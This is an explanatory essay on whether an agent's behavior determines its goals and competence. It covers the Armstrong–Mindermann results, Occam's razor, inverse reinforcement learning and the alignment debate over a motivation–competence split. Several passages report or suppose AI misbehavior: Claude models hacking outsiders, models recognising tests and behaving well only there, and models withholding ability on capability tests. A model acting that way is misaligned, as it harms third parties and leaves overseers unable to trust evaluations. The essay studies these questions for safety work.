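# Can a model's behavior be uniquely split into goals and competences?

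## The question and the terms it needs

People usually explain what an agent does by what it wants and how good it is at getting it. A student who fails an exam may lack the ability or may not care about passing, and a teacher who picks the wrong explanation will also pick the wrong remedy. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems to act as people intend, make the same division when they ask whether a model failed because it was unable to do the task or because it was pursuing a different goal. It is an open question whether this division is unique. More than one split between goals and competence may fit an agent's behavior, and even full knowledge of its inner workings may not narrow them to one.

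On move 19 of a game, a chess program's queen takes a pawn, the opponent's bishop takes the queen, and the program soon loses. The program may be a weak player that was trying to win and overlooked the bishop. It may be a strong player that was trying to lose and gave up the queen on purpose. Or it may have no aim at all, since a table with one move for every position, filled in by rolling dice, could produce the same game by chance.

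A program that wanted only to lose could expose its king in the first two moves and invite immediate checkmate. This program held out much longer, but it could still be a strong player that wants to lose while passing for a beginner. Such a player would make a beginner's moves in every game, including the occasional good one, so watching more games would not expose it.

### The same case in symbols

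The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process, which models an agent acting step by step in a world where the next state depends only on the current state and action. It has a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, and a transition rule *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. In chess, a state is a position with the program to move, an action is a legal move, and the transition rule includes the opponent's reply.

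Four more terms go on top of this.

- A **policy** π is a complete rule for what the agent does in each state. It is the formal stand-in for behavior, and a generous one, since nobody has watched a chess program in every possible position.
- A **reward function** *R* gives a number for each state and action, which measures how much the agent is taken to want it. It stands in for goals.
- A **planner** *p* is a function that turns a reward function into a policy. It stands in for competence, and it contains all the agent's skill, bias and error. A perfect planner returns the policy with the highest total reward. A hurried one might look a single move ahead.
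- A **decomposition** of π is a pair (*p*, *R*) that produces it, so that *p*(*R*) = π.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann set up the problem this way in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) and proved that behavior alone cannot determine the pair, even for an observer who prefers simple explanations.

The move that lost the game shows how the equation works. Let *R* be material won minus material lost, with the usual values of 1 for a pawn and 9 for a queen. The program can take the pawn, which wins 1 and then loses 9, or retreat, which leaves material unchanged. A near-sighted planner counts only what the move itself captures, while a far-sighted planner also counts the opponent's reply.

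| Explanation | Planner | Reward | Taking the pawn | Retreating | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak player trying to win | near-sighted | *R* | +1 | 0 | takes |
| Strong player trying to lose | far-sighted | −*R* | +8 | 0 | takes |
| No aim | fixed table | 0 everywhere | ignored | ignored | takes |
| Strong player trying to win | far-sighted | *R* | −8 | 0 | retreats |

The observed move rules out every pair that would have produced a different move, which here eliminates the last row and leaves three. Behavior therefore carries information about goals and competence. Another position would rule out more. If the bishop were off the board, the pawn could be taken safely. The near-sighted player would take it for +1, while the far-sighted loser would count it as −1 and retreat. But the strong player that wants to pass for a beginner would also take it, and so would a lookup table that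 happened to list that move.

Statisticians call a quantity **identifiable** when the data, given stated assumptions, fix it uniquely, and partially identifiable when they only narrow it to a set. In the equation *p*(*R*) = π, the policy π alone does not identify the planner *p* or the reward *R*, just as *xy* = 12 does not determine *x* or *y* unless one of them is known. Observing more games helps an observer infer the policy from a record of play, but it does not help separate the policy into a planner and a reward, because that step already starts from the complete policy.

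Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from observed behavior. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published early algorithms for it in 2000. IRL usually infers the reward by fixing the planner in advance, for instance by assuming that the agent acts optimally, or optimally with random slips.

### Three separate questions

Arguments about goals and competences often conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether observers can find the right split, whether a right split exists, and whether a split that is not unique can still be useful.

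A traditional chess engine shows that a split between goals and competences can exist even when observers cannot find it. The engine's evaluation function scores positions, and its search routine looks ahead for moves that lead to high scores. Its programmer can point to each in the source code. Someone who has only the record of its games may be unable to reconstruct either one, but their guesses can still be wrong, because both parts exist in the code.

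A neural network trained to map a board straight to a move is a harder case. Nobody wrote an evaluation function into it, and training may or may not have produced a part that does the same job. If it did not, there may be no split for an observer to find. This conclusion depends on philosophy as well as engineering. On one view, interpretationism, having beliefs and desires just means that attributing them explains and predicts a system's behavior well, so the system doesn't need a separate component for each.

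All decompositions of a policy π predict the same behavior from an unchanged agent, in every state the policy covers, because they all return π. Their predictions differ when someone alters one of the parts. Suppose the losing program gets ten times as much computing time per move, and that more time improves planning. If the program is a weak player trying to win, it should begin to win. If it is a strong player trying to lose, it should go on losing, and if it is the dice-rolled table, it will play exactly as before. Knowing which explanation is right therefore hardly helps to predict the program's next game, but it is very useful to someone about to upgrade the program, and AI developers upgrade their systems constantly.

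### Where alignment relies on the split

In April 2018 Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed the training of AI systems from human feedback, proposed a definition of alignment based on an AI's goals. An AI is aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. Christiano meant this as a statement about motives. An assistant who learns more about an employer will make fewer mistakes about what the employer wants, which makes the assistant better but no more aligned. Christiano also thought that it may make no sense to ask whether an assistant is aligned with its operator if the assistant is too limited to recognize the operator or communicate with them.

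In a comment, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, recast the definition as a "motivation-competence decomposition", which splits the problem into building a system that tries to do what people want and making it competent enough to succeed. Shah compared this with an older division, in which researchers first define the behavior they want and then find a way to optimize for it. Under that approach, a slightly wrong definition can lead to very bad results. Shah argued that a well-meaning system will also make mistakes, but that they are much less likely to cause something like human extinction, so motivation is the urgent subproblem. One drawback Shah listed is that the new division is imprecise and informal, whereas the older one can draw on the mathematics of expected utility.

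Shah's argument gives researchers a reason to work on one half first. They can act on it only if they can sort failures into the two halves reasonably well, and the replies to Shah challenge that assumption in different ways.

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on alignment, agreed that the division could be useful but objected to what it counts as "competence". That category would include helping people understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation by other AI systems. Dai considered both problems crucial and urgent. A system with good motives could fail at either, for example by giving people so much power so quickly that their moral development cannot keep up. Christiano accepted that a definition is a bad way to decide which research comes first, but maintained that the problems are different in kind and that people should be able to discuss them separately. So far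 the dispute is about priorities, and both sides can agree on which problems count as competence.

Another of Dai's examples casts doubt on the distinction between motivation and competence. An AI that imitates a human is paired with a superintelligent oracle, a system that answers questions. The imitation carelessly asks an unsafe question, and the oracle, in answering, begins to optimize for something destructive. Shah called this a failure of competence, since the imitation does not want the world destroyed and did not foresee that its question would lead there. Dai replied that it also looks like a failure of motivation, because once the oracle has started, the system as a whole is no longer trying to do what its operator wants. Shah then conceded that the combined system does not really have a single motivation, and that the decomposition is the wrong tool for it. Christiano preferred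 to say that the system is unaligned in situations where the human would ask such questions. Dai pointed out that this makes alignment a property of a system together with a situation.

Shah's concession matters because whether the case counts as a failure of motivation depends on whether we treat the imitation or the whole assembly as the agent, and both descriptions fit the same events. Many current AI products combine several models and tools, so there is often a similar choice about what to count as "the agent". Shah also granted that nobody could yet formally specify what kind of thing a motivation is in a way that would let researchers solve the competence problem without knowing the details of the motivation solution.

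Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, raised a related difficulty using IRL. Suppose an AI infers its user's goals from the user's behavior, but starts from a poor model of how people make mistakes and ends up with an entirely wrong reward function. One can describe this AI as trying to do what the user wants but being mistaken about what that is, or as competently pursuing something the user never wanted. In the notation above, its policy decomposes either into the user's reward and a faulty planner or into a different reward and a good planner. Kosoy concluded that alignment in Christiano's sense seems to depend on how people interpret an algorithm as well as on the algorithm itself.

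Companies now have to make such attributions about systems already in use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's list of criticisms of the AI developer Anthropic. One concerns a letter to Congress about incidents in which Anthropic's model Claude hacked outsiders. In the letter, the company blamed a misconfiguration and denied that the incidents were evidence of misaligned goals. By Calvin's account, the company later walked this back, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that it could have handled the matter better.

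Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) builds the division between goals and competences into its safety argument. It first argues that the company's models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". It then makes three separate claims about misalignment: the expected harm from known misalignment is low, severe misalignment that runs through a model's behavior unnoticed is very unlikely, and the expected harm from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is also low.

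METR, an organization that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of alignment training and safeguards. They found that the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly lightweight and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions.

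So the reviewers accepted the conclusion largely because of the evidence about competence. That reassurance lasts only until models gain the missing abilities, and Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. Good evidence about a model's goals would last longer, but it is harder to get. In March, in a review of an earlier Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had warned that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, might be weakening the company's alignment assessment. A model that behaves well because its aims are good can produce the same transcript as one that behaves well because it has noticed the test. METR still judged the risk from Opus 4.6 very low but not negligible, and added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already spent weeks in public use without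 a major incident.

Tests of ability are open to a similar doubt. A model may score low because it cannot do the task or because it is withholding its ability, so a low score is evidence of inability only if we assume the model tried.

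## Why behavior alone cannot separate goals from planning ability

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, NeurIPS 2018) extends this doubt about test scores to every goal and every kind of behavior. It considers the most favorable case for an observer, who fully knows the environment and the agent's policy π and only has to find the planner *p* and the reward *R* behind the policy.

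Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an observer who sees only behavior cannot rule out any reward function. They also argued that Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, does not help. They proved part of this claim, and the part they left as a conjecture is the most open to challenge.

### Any reward fits any policy

Theorem 1 of the paper has two parts. First, for every policy π and every reward function *R*, some planner *p* satisfies *p*(*R*) = π. One such planner returns π for every reward function, including *R*. Second, for any planner capable of producing π, some reward function makes it do so. This is true by definition, because a planner is capable of producing π only if it returns π for some reward function.

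Both proofs are trivial, as Armstrong and Mindermann say, because the definition of a planner is so loose that any function from rewards to policies counts, even one that ignores its input. In the chess example, the losing move was consistent with wanting to win if the planner was near-sighted. The theorem guarantees that any reward can be made consistent with the observed behavior by pairing it with a suitable planner.

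A student's day gives an example small enough to work through by hand. It has two states, morning and evening, and two actions, studying and playing video games. Morning leads to evening whichever action the student takes, and the day ends after the evening. The student's policy is to study in the morning and play in the evening.

Three of the explanations below are degenerate decompositions, which fit the behavior perfectly but put everything into one part and leave the other trivial. They use these ingredients:

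- The indifferent planner *I* returns the student's policy for any reward.
- The greedy planner *G* takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The reward *D* gives 1 for whatever the student actually does and 0 for anything else.

The reward −*R* is *R* with the sign of every value flipped. The planner −*p* flips the sign of the reward it receives and then plans as *p* would, so (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). The anti-greedy planner −*G* therefore takes the action with the lowest reward.

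The fourth explanation, which most people would give, is that the student wants to study at both times of day but is weak-willed in the evening. *R* gives 1 for studying and 0 for playing, and the planner *p* picks the action with the higher number after adding a temptation bonus of 1.5 to playing in the evening. The fifth explanation is the same, but with the signs of both *R* and *p* flipped.

| Pair | Morning: study | Morning: play | Evening: study | Evening: play | How the planner chooses |
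|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (*I*, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ignores the numbers, returns the policy |
| (*G*, *D*) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | highest number |
| (−*G*, −*D*) | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | lowest number |
| (*p*, *R*), weak-willed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | highest number after the evening bonus |
| (−*p*, −*R*), its twin | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | reverses the signs, then as in the row above |

All five rows produce studying in the morning and playing in the evening. In the weak-willed row, studying scores 1 against 0 for playing in the morning, and playing scores 1.5 against 1 for studying in the evening. In the last row the student dislikes studying, but the planner reverses the −1 to a 1, adds the same bonus, and makes the same two choices. The behavior is therefore consistent even with the absurd explanation that the student studies every morning out of perversity and plays in the evening, as they prefer, because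 temptation is stronger than the perversity.

An assistant trying to help the student would act differently depending on which reward it maximized. With *R*, it would get the student to study in the evening too. With −*R*, it would arrange a full day of games. With *D*, it would leave everything as it is, with −*D* it would swap the two activities, and with a reward of zero it would have no reason to do anything.

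*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) includes a construction closely related to the pair (*G*, *D*). It treats agents that choose actions at random, with higher-value actions more likely. For such an agent, the logarithm of each action's probability is a reward function that reproduces the behavior exactly. An analyst can compute this reward function from the behavior alone, without learning anything about why the agent acts that way.

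### The cost of serving the wrong reward

Since every reward remains possible, an AI serving the agent might look for a policy that does acceptably well under all of them. A second result limits how well this can work.

A policy's **regret** under a reward function is the highest expected total reward that any policy could get minus the expected total that this policy gets. Whatever policy an AI adopts, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst possible regret.

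The proof needs only the sign flip. Reversing every reward reverses every total, so *V*(π, −*R*) = −*V*(π, *R*). Let *high* and *low* be the best and worst totals that any policy could collect under *R*. Under −*R* the best total is then −*low*. Adding the regrets of π under the two rewards gives

(*high* − *V*(π, *R*)) + (−*low* + *V*(π, *R*)) = *high* − *low*.

Whatever policy the AI follows, its two regrets add up to the full gap between best and worst, so one of them must be at least half the gap. Choosing the *R* with the widest gap gives the bound.

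In the student's day, with rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible difference in total reward between two plans is 4. For example, if studying is worth 1 and playing −1 at both times, a day of study earns 2 and a day of games earns −2. An assistant that follows any fixed plan can have a regret of 4, because the true reward might be −1 for everything in the plan and 1 for the alternatives. An assistant that flips a coin each time limits its regret to half of that, 2, and no other policy does better. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains a similar case, in which an agent moves between two states without knowing which one gives the reward. Its best policy is to alternate between them, which loses half of the attainable value.

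Armstrong and Mindermann took the bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents whose reward signal may be distorted. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower drives its reward sensor to the maximum. The shower reward may be false, but the reward for baking cakes may be the false one instead. Without some assumption about the distortion, the robot cannot determine what to do. An unknown planner obscures the true reward in the same way as an unknown distortion. In the reviews published by NIPS (2018), now NeurIPS, one anonymous reviewer saw little novelty in applying the bound to planners and advised Armstrong and Mindermann to emphasize their argument about simplicity.

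The bound also describes only the worst case over all rewards, including a reward for the exact opposite of everything a person does. An observer who finds some rewards more likely than others can do much better on average. But the observer needs a basis for those probabilities, and must also assign a probability to each possible planner before seeing any behavior, because calculating how likely a policy is under a given reward requires averaging over the planners. Occam's razor is an obvious candidate for supplying these probabilities because it seems to require no knowledge of the agent.

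### The simplicity argument

The usual way to make Occam's razor precise is **Kolmogorov complexity**. An object's complexity *K* is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while a million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list itself. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) shows how to turn these lengths into probabilities. Each program starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length, and programs that fail to reproduce the data are discarded. The remaining programs keep their relative weights, so each extra bit of length makes an explanation half as probable.

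This need not favor the sensible explanation of the student. Each degenerate pair contains a copy of the whole policy in one part, and policies can be enormous. But the sensible pair also has to produce the whole policy, so it carries that information too. Armstrong and Mindermann built their argument on this point.

They start from six basic operations that any ordinary programming language can express briefly:

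1. Attach a reward of zero to a planner.
2. Attach the greedy planner to a reward.
3. Run a planner on a reward to get a policy.
4. Flip the signs of both planner and reward.
5. Turn a policy into the planner that always returns it.
6. Turn a policy into the reward that gives 1 for following it.

Chaining these operations turns any pair that fits the behavior into any of the degenerate pairs. Operation 3 recovers the policy π from the pair, operation 5 turns π into the indifferent planner, and operation 1 adds the zero reward, which gives (*I*, 0). Operations 3, 6 and 2 give (*G*, *D*), and applying operation 4 to that pair gives (−*G*, −*D*). Operation 4 alone turns (*p*, *R*) into (−*p*, −*R*).

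A programming language is ***c*-reasonable** if none of these four conversions lengthens the shortest description of a pair by more than *c* bits. Armstrong and Mindermann also call two pairs comparable in complexity when their complexities differ by at most *c* bits. They require only that *c* be intuitively low, without giving a number.

Proposition 7 now follows. If the shortest description of any pair that fits the behavior takes *m* bits, converting that pair into (*I*, 0) gives a pair that also fits the behavior and takes at most *m* + *c* bits. The same holds for the other two degenerate pairs, so all three are within *c* bits of the minimum.

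Proposition 8 covers sign flips like the one that separates the two explanations of the student's behavior. Converting (*p*, *R*) into (−*p*, −*R*) adds at most *c* bits of complexity. Flipping the signs again restores the original pair, so the complexities of the two pairs differ by at most *c* bits.

Both propositions are proved for any *c*-reasonable language. They show that the degenerate pairs come close to the minimum, but the sensible pair may come just as close, so the propositions don't establish that Occam's razor picks a degenerate pair.

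What "close" means depends on *c*. A difference of 20 bits is less than three characters of ordinary text, but under the weighting that Ruffini describes, it gives odds of about a million to one. A NIPS reviewer similarly objected that the constants in the submitted draft could be large, and asked for an upper limit on them. Concluding that an observer who favors simplicity would choose a degenerate explanation also requires the claim that the sensible pair is longer by more than these constants.

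### The conjecture about human bias

That further claim, Conjecture 9, states that in a reasonable language, the complexity of a sensible pair for a human policy is not close to the minimum. A "sensible" pair is one that agrees with human judgments about what is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann could not define the word formally, and they pointed out that doing so would probably solve the problem, since an algorithm could then search for the best pair. They offered three qualitative arguments for the conjecture.

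The first concerns how detailed human biases are. In one well-known experiment on anchoring bias, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A sensible decomposition has to specify how strong this bias is for each person and product, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair lets us calculate how far a person's choices fall short of their goals in every situation. The degenerate pairs make this calculation uninformative, because the shortfall is always zero under (*I*, 0) and (*G*, *D*), and always one point per step under (−*G*, −*D*).

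The second argument is that judgments about rationality depend on who makes them. American and Indian subjects explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. People disagreed about which choice was rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choices between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions also affects what people report about their own values. A particular decomposition would therefore include information about the judge that is absent from the behavior, and describing this information takes additional bits.

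The third argument is historical. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple procedure for inferring preferences from behavior, and they have not found one. The best-known attempt, the economists' theory of revealed preference, assumes that people want whatever they choose, so a person who fails to reach an achievable goal appears not to have wanted it.

These arguments show convincingly that a sensible decomposition is complicated, but the conjecture is about whether it is more complicated than other decompositions that generate the same behavior. Human behavior is extremely complicated, so even a long sensible decomposition could be the shortest way to generate it.

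*Preferences and biases, the information argument*, a short post by Armstrong, tries to close this gap. It argues that biases and preferences together contain more information than the full policy does, so no one can extract them from the policy without adding something. But information that is hard to extract from an object need not make the object's description any longer. For example, a short program might generate a million digits from a secret starting number. Someone who sees only the digits may have no practical way to find that number. Yet if the program is the shortest description of the digits, a description of both the digits and the starting number is hardly longer, because the program already contains both. Goals and biases could be related to behavior in the same way. The argument assumes that they are not, which is what it needs to prove.

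If a compact planner *p* and reward *R* produced the student's behavior π, and running *p* on *R* were the shortest way to generate it, then the shortest program for the indifferent planner would contain them both. It would run *p* on *R* and return π regardless of its input. The degenerate pair would then be the true pair plus a little extra code, so a search through programs in order of length might well reach the true pair first. By the paper's standard, though, the two pairs would be tied, because they would lie within *c* bits of each other. Any remaining preference would depend on details of the programming language.

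Such a narrow margin is dangerous when the alternative to *R* is −*R*. Suppose an AI considers only these two rewards and gives *R* a probability of *w*. Its expected reward is *wR* − (1 − *w*)*R* = (2*w* − 1)*R*, so it maximizes *R* if *w* is slightly above one half and minimizes *R* if *w* is slightly below. A difference of a few bits in description length, perhaps because the language has a shorter word for "highest" than for "lowest", would decide whether the AI gets the student a tutor or a games console.

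Armstrong and Mindermann's draft had treated the gap more formally. According to the NIPS reviewer, it derived a theorem from the assumption that human biases remain complex even for someone who knows the policy. The reviewer called this assumption strong and unjustified, but found Armstrong and Mindermann's reply convincing and raised the paper's score. The conjecture in the later version states more fairly what they had shown, but it is hard to test. As Ruffini notes, no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every object, although some can find upper bounds. Researchers could show that a sensible pair is simple by writing a short program for it, but failing to find one would not show that none exists.

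The conjecture still seems more likely true than false for humans. The shortest description of how a brain produces human behavior probably refers to mechanisms that no one has labeled "planner" or "reward". Someone would have to decide which mechanisms count as the person's goals and which as obstacles to them, and recording those decisions would make the description longer.

### Changing the language or the measure

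Kolmogorov complexity depends on the choice of programming language. Switching between two languages changes every complexity by at most a fixed amount, but that amount depends on the languages and can be arbitrarily large. For example, a language could use the single character 0 for the sensible pair and require a very long program for every other pair. This language would fail the test of *c*-reasonableness, because flipping both signs in the sensible pair would give a pair that needs a very long program. But Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general, so their propositions depend on a standard they chose.

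A more realistic proposal is a language that comes with a library of human psychology, in which "weak-willed in the evening" is a short phrase. This could well make Conjecture 9 false. Propositions 7 and 8 would still hold as long as the six operations stayed short to describe, because a short description of the sensible pair gives a short description of the degenerate ones. The library would also contain somebody's judgments about which behavior counts as a mistake. Armstrong's post allows that an AI that understands human concepts well might need only a pointer to a body of psychological research and an instruction to treat it as roughly true. That instruction is a normative assumption, meaning one that the AI cannot learn from behavior.

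Another suggestion is to count a program's running time as well as its length. The pair (*G*, *D*) looks wasteful by this measure, because the greedy planner must check the reward of every available action, and each check runs the whole policy again. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two such measures, one that adds the running time to the length and one that adds the logarithm of the running time. The pair (*I*, 0) is unaffected, since it runs the policy once and doesn't use the reward. The other two degenerate pairs still count as simple if the planner is allowed to read the reward's program code, because it can then detect that the code is the policy in a wrapper and run the policy once. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch this proof, and the extra condition makes the result weaker than Proposition 7.

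Limiting the complexity of only the reward or only the planner does not help either, because (*I*, 0) has the simplest possible reward and (*G*, *D*) has one of the simplest possible planners. Requiring both parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but one could then explain the student's mornings with (*I*, 0) and the evenings with (*G*, *D*), and shift the boundary between them until the combined planner and reward are about equally complex. An observer can ban any list of bad explanations, but slightly different ones will still fit the behavior.

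Vanessa Kosoy's work on measuring agency offers a more principled solution. It counts a policy as pursuing a goal only if describing any policy that does as well takes much longer than describing the goal. This excludes *D*, since a description of *D* already contains the policy. In a discussion of *The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023*, Kosoy described the version that ignores how much computation a policy requires as only a toy model. The approach also recognizes only goals that an agent achieves well. "Always study" is a simpler policy than the student's and earns more under *R*, so the student would not count as wanting to study. The approach rules out the sign-flipped twin by assuming that agents are good at getting what they want, which is an assumption about the planner.

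### Collecting more evidence

More data would not resolve this ambiguity, because the observer already has the complete policy. Observing the same agent in many environments reduces some ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning, but those arise when the planner is known. When the planner is unknown, a new environment only adds more states, and the indifferent planner and the reward *D* can be extended to cover them.

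What people say they want does not settle the question either, because speaking is also an action. A state can include everything that has happened so far, including a conversation, so the complete policy already covers what a student would say to any question. If the student sighs in the evening, "I really should be studying," the reward *D* gives 1 for sighing those words. To treat the sigh as evidence that the student wants to study but is weak-willed, the observer has to assume that the student is sincere and has some insight into their own motives. Most people make this assumption without noticing, and it is usually a good one, but it does not follow from the behavior.

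Even an experiment on the agent's abilities runs into this difficulty. Suppose the losing chess program gets extra computing time and begins to win. We can treat computing time as part of the state, and the new, larger policy again has an indifferent planner and a sign-flipped twin. Only if we assume that extra time improves planning does the experiment favor the explanation that the program was trying to win but played badly. That assumption is much weaker than perfect rationality, which suggests that small additions to the evidence might rule out many explanations.

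Another objection is that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and that split also has degenerate versions. The laws could be a complete list of everything that happens, with empty initial conditions, or the initial conditions could contain the list and the laws do nothing. If Occam's razor could not rule out these versions, physics would have the same problem. Another post by Armstrong, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, gives one answer. If two physical theories always make identical predictions, it does not matter in practice which one a physicist uses. But when two reward functions predict the same behavior, the actions an AI should take can still be opposite depending on which one it serves.

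This answer is only partly satisfying. Physicists also ask what would have happened under different conditions, and a law that merely lists events can't usefully answer that. So they do rely on the split between laws and conditions, and they seem to find a good one. But they can often set up the different conditions and observe the result, and the regularities they discover continue to hold. The comparable test for goals and planning ability would keep an agent's planner and give it a new reward, which nobody knows how to do to a person.

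### How far the result reaches beyond people

Armstrong and Mindermann wrote about human preferences because they wanted AI systems to learn them, but their Theorem 1, regret bound and Propositions 7 and 8 hold for any policy in a Markov decision process, whether it belongs to a student, a chess program or a language model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) accordingly treats inverse reinforcement learning as a direct instance of attributing goals to an agent.

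Conjecture 9 does not transfer as easily to models, because the evidence for it comes from human anchoring, cultural differences and the history of economics. A traditional chess engine is probably a counterexample to any version that covers all agents. A few thousand lines of search and evaluation code generate its moves in more positions than anyone could list, and there may be no shorter program that does this. Its true decomposition would then be about as simple as the degenerate ones, with complexity near the minimum. Nobody knows what the shortest description of a large neural network looks like. It could be a program that repeats the network's training. That program would contain the training reward, but the trained network might not be pursuing that reward.

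In practice, observers of AI systems also know less than the theorem assumes, because they see only a sample of a model's behavior and must infer the rest. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines how much an observer can infer without knowing how the agent represents its world, and finds limits on predicting what the agent will do after its circumstances change.

People rely on shared assumptions when they interpret other people or animals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that anyone watching an animal can be fairly sure that it wants to eat, escape, fight or mate, and can work out from its actions what it believes. There is no comparable list for language models, and researchers disagree about whether they have drives at all. A model that only talks is even harder to interpret because it produces only statements, whereas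 an animal's actions can reveal what its calls conceal. When two of the model's statements conflict, it is unclear which one should count as its belief.

Developers can look inside an AI system as well as observe its behavior, and an appendix by Armstrong and Mindermann illustrates what this could add. Alice holds a full house at poker and must decide whether to call Bob's bet. She may want to win the money, or she may want to lose it to Bob as a form of flirtation. Alice calls. One program that would produce this decision estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Another estimates her chance from Bob's confident manner and calls if it is below one half. Anyone who reads the code can tell that the first program is trying to win and the second is trying to lose, as long as the variable names are accurate. A trained network's internal variables have no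 names, so developers have to work out what each one represents before they can identify a goal.

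## What stays ambiguous when the planning method is known

An observer who knew how the student plans could discard most explanations of the student's day. If the student plans perfectly, for example, the planner that ignores its reward, the reversed planners and the weak-willed planner are all wrong. Only the reward remains unknown, which is the usual starting point of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

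Even when the planning method is known, behavior does not determine the reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell characterized all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal. These always include a reward of zero everywhere, because it makes all policies equally good. They also include the reward *D*, which gives 1 for whatever the student does. An observer can exclude these two by assumption, but infinitely many less obvious candidates remain.

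### The standard models of behavior

IRL researchers call the assumed link between reward and behavior a **behavioral model**, which is a planner the observer chooses in advance. Three models dominate the field, and all of them use a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so a reward that arrives *t* steps from now counts for γ^*t* times its size. The reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) may now also depend on the next state *s*′. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and chooses perfectly from then on.

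- **Optimality.** The agent always takes an action with the highest *Q*(*s*, *a*).
- **Boltzmann rationality.** The agent takes action *a* with probability exp(β*Q*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ exp(β*Q*(*s*, *a*′)), where the sum runs over all available actions *a*′ and β is a positive number. Better actions are more likely, but every action has some chance.
- **Maximal causal entropy.** The agent follows the policy that maximizes the expected value of Σ γ^*t* (*R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) + α*H*(π(*s*ₜ))). Here *H* is entropy, a measure of how random the agent's choice is, and the positive number α sets how much randomness is worth.

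A Boltzmann-rational agent choosing between actions worth 2 and 1 takes the better one 73% of the time when β = 1 and 99% of the time when β = 5. Requiring β to be positive rules out the sign-flipped counterpart from the student's day, since an agent with a negative β would favor its worst actions.

The two noisy models differ in how they treat future mistakes. A Boltzmann-rational agent makes random mistakes but values each action as if it will make no more, while a maximal causal entropy agent accounts for its own later randomness. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a traveler choosing between a direct train and a slightly faster route with several connections. A perfect planner takes the faster route, but someone who might miss a connection may prefer the direct train. Maximal causal entropy roughly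 captures this caution.

An agent's mistakes help an observer work out how strongly it prefers one action to another. If a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 takes one action 88% of the time and the only alternative 12% of the time, the first is worth 2 more than the second. A perfect agent would take the better action every time, whether the difference was 2 or 200. But these percentages only compare actions within a state, so they do not show how much better it is to be in one state than in another.

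Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count how many numbers in the reward function a policy leaves undetermined. With *n* states and *k* actions, the reward function consists of *nk* numbers. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so a policy supplies only *n*(*k* − 1) independent numbers. That leaves *n* numbers undetermined, one for each state.

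### Rewards that cancel over time

**Potential shaping** accounts for these missing numbers. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). It starts from a potential function Φ, which assigns any number at all to each state, and changes the reward to

*R*′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Take a world with two states, A and B, in which the agent can stay or move at every step. Let γ = 0.9, Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10.

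| Step | Calculation | Added reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0.9 × 0 − 0 | 0 |
| Move from A to B | 0.9 × 10 − 0 | 9 |
| Stay in B | 0.9 × 10 − 10 | −1 |
| Move from B to A | 0.9 × 0 − 10 | −10 |

The agent gains 9 by moving from A to B, but later losses cancel that gain. If it goes straight back to A, it loses 10 one step later, which counts as 9 after discounting. If it stays in B forever, it loses 1 at every later step, and the discounted losses 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … also add up to 9. Every path that starts in A therefore gains nothing overall, and every path that starts in B loses exactly 10.

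Shaping lowers the total reward of every path by the potential of its first state. The agent cannot change where it starts, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Within a state, shaping lowers the value of every action by the same amount, so the Boltzmann probabilities don't change either. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than shaping or multiplying all rewards by a positive number can make the optimal policy worse.

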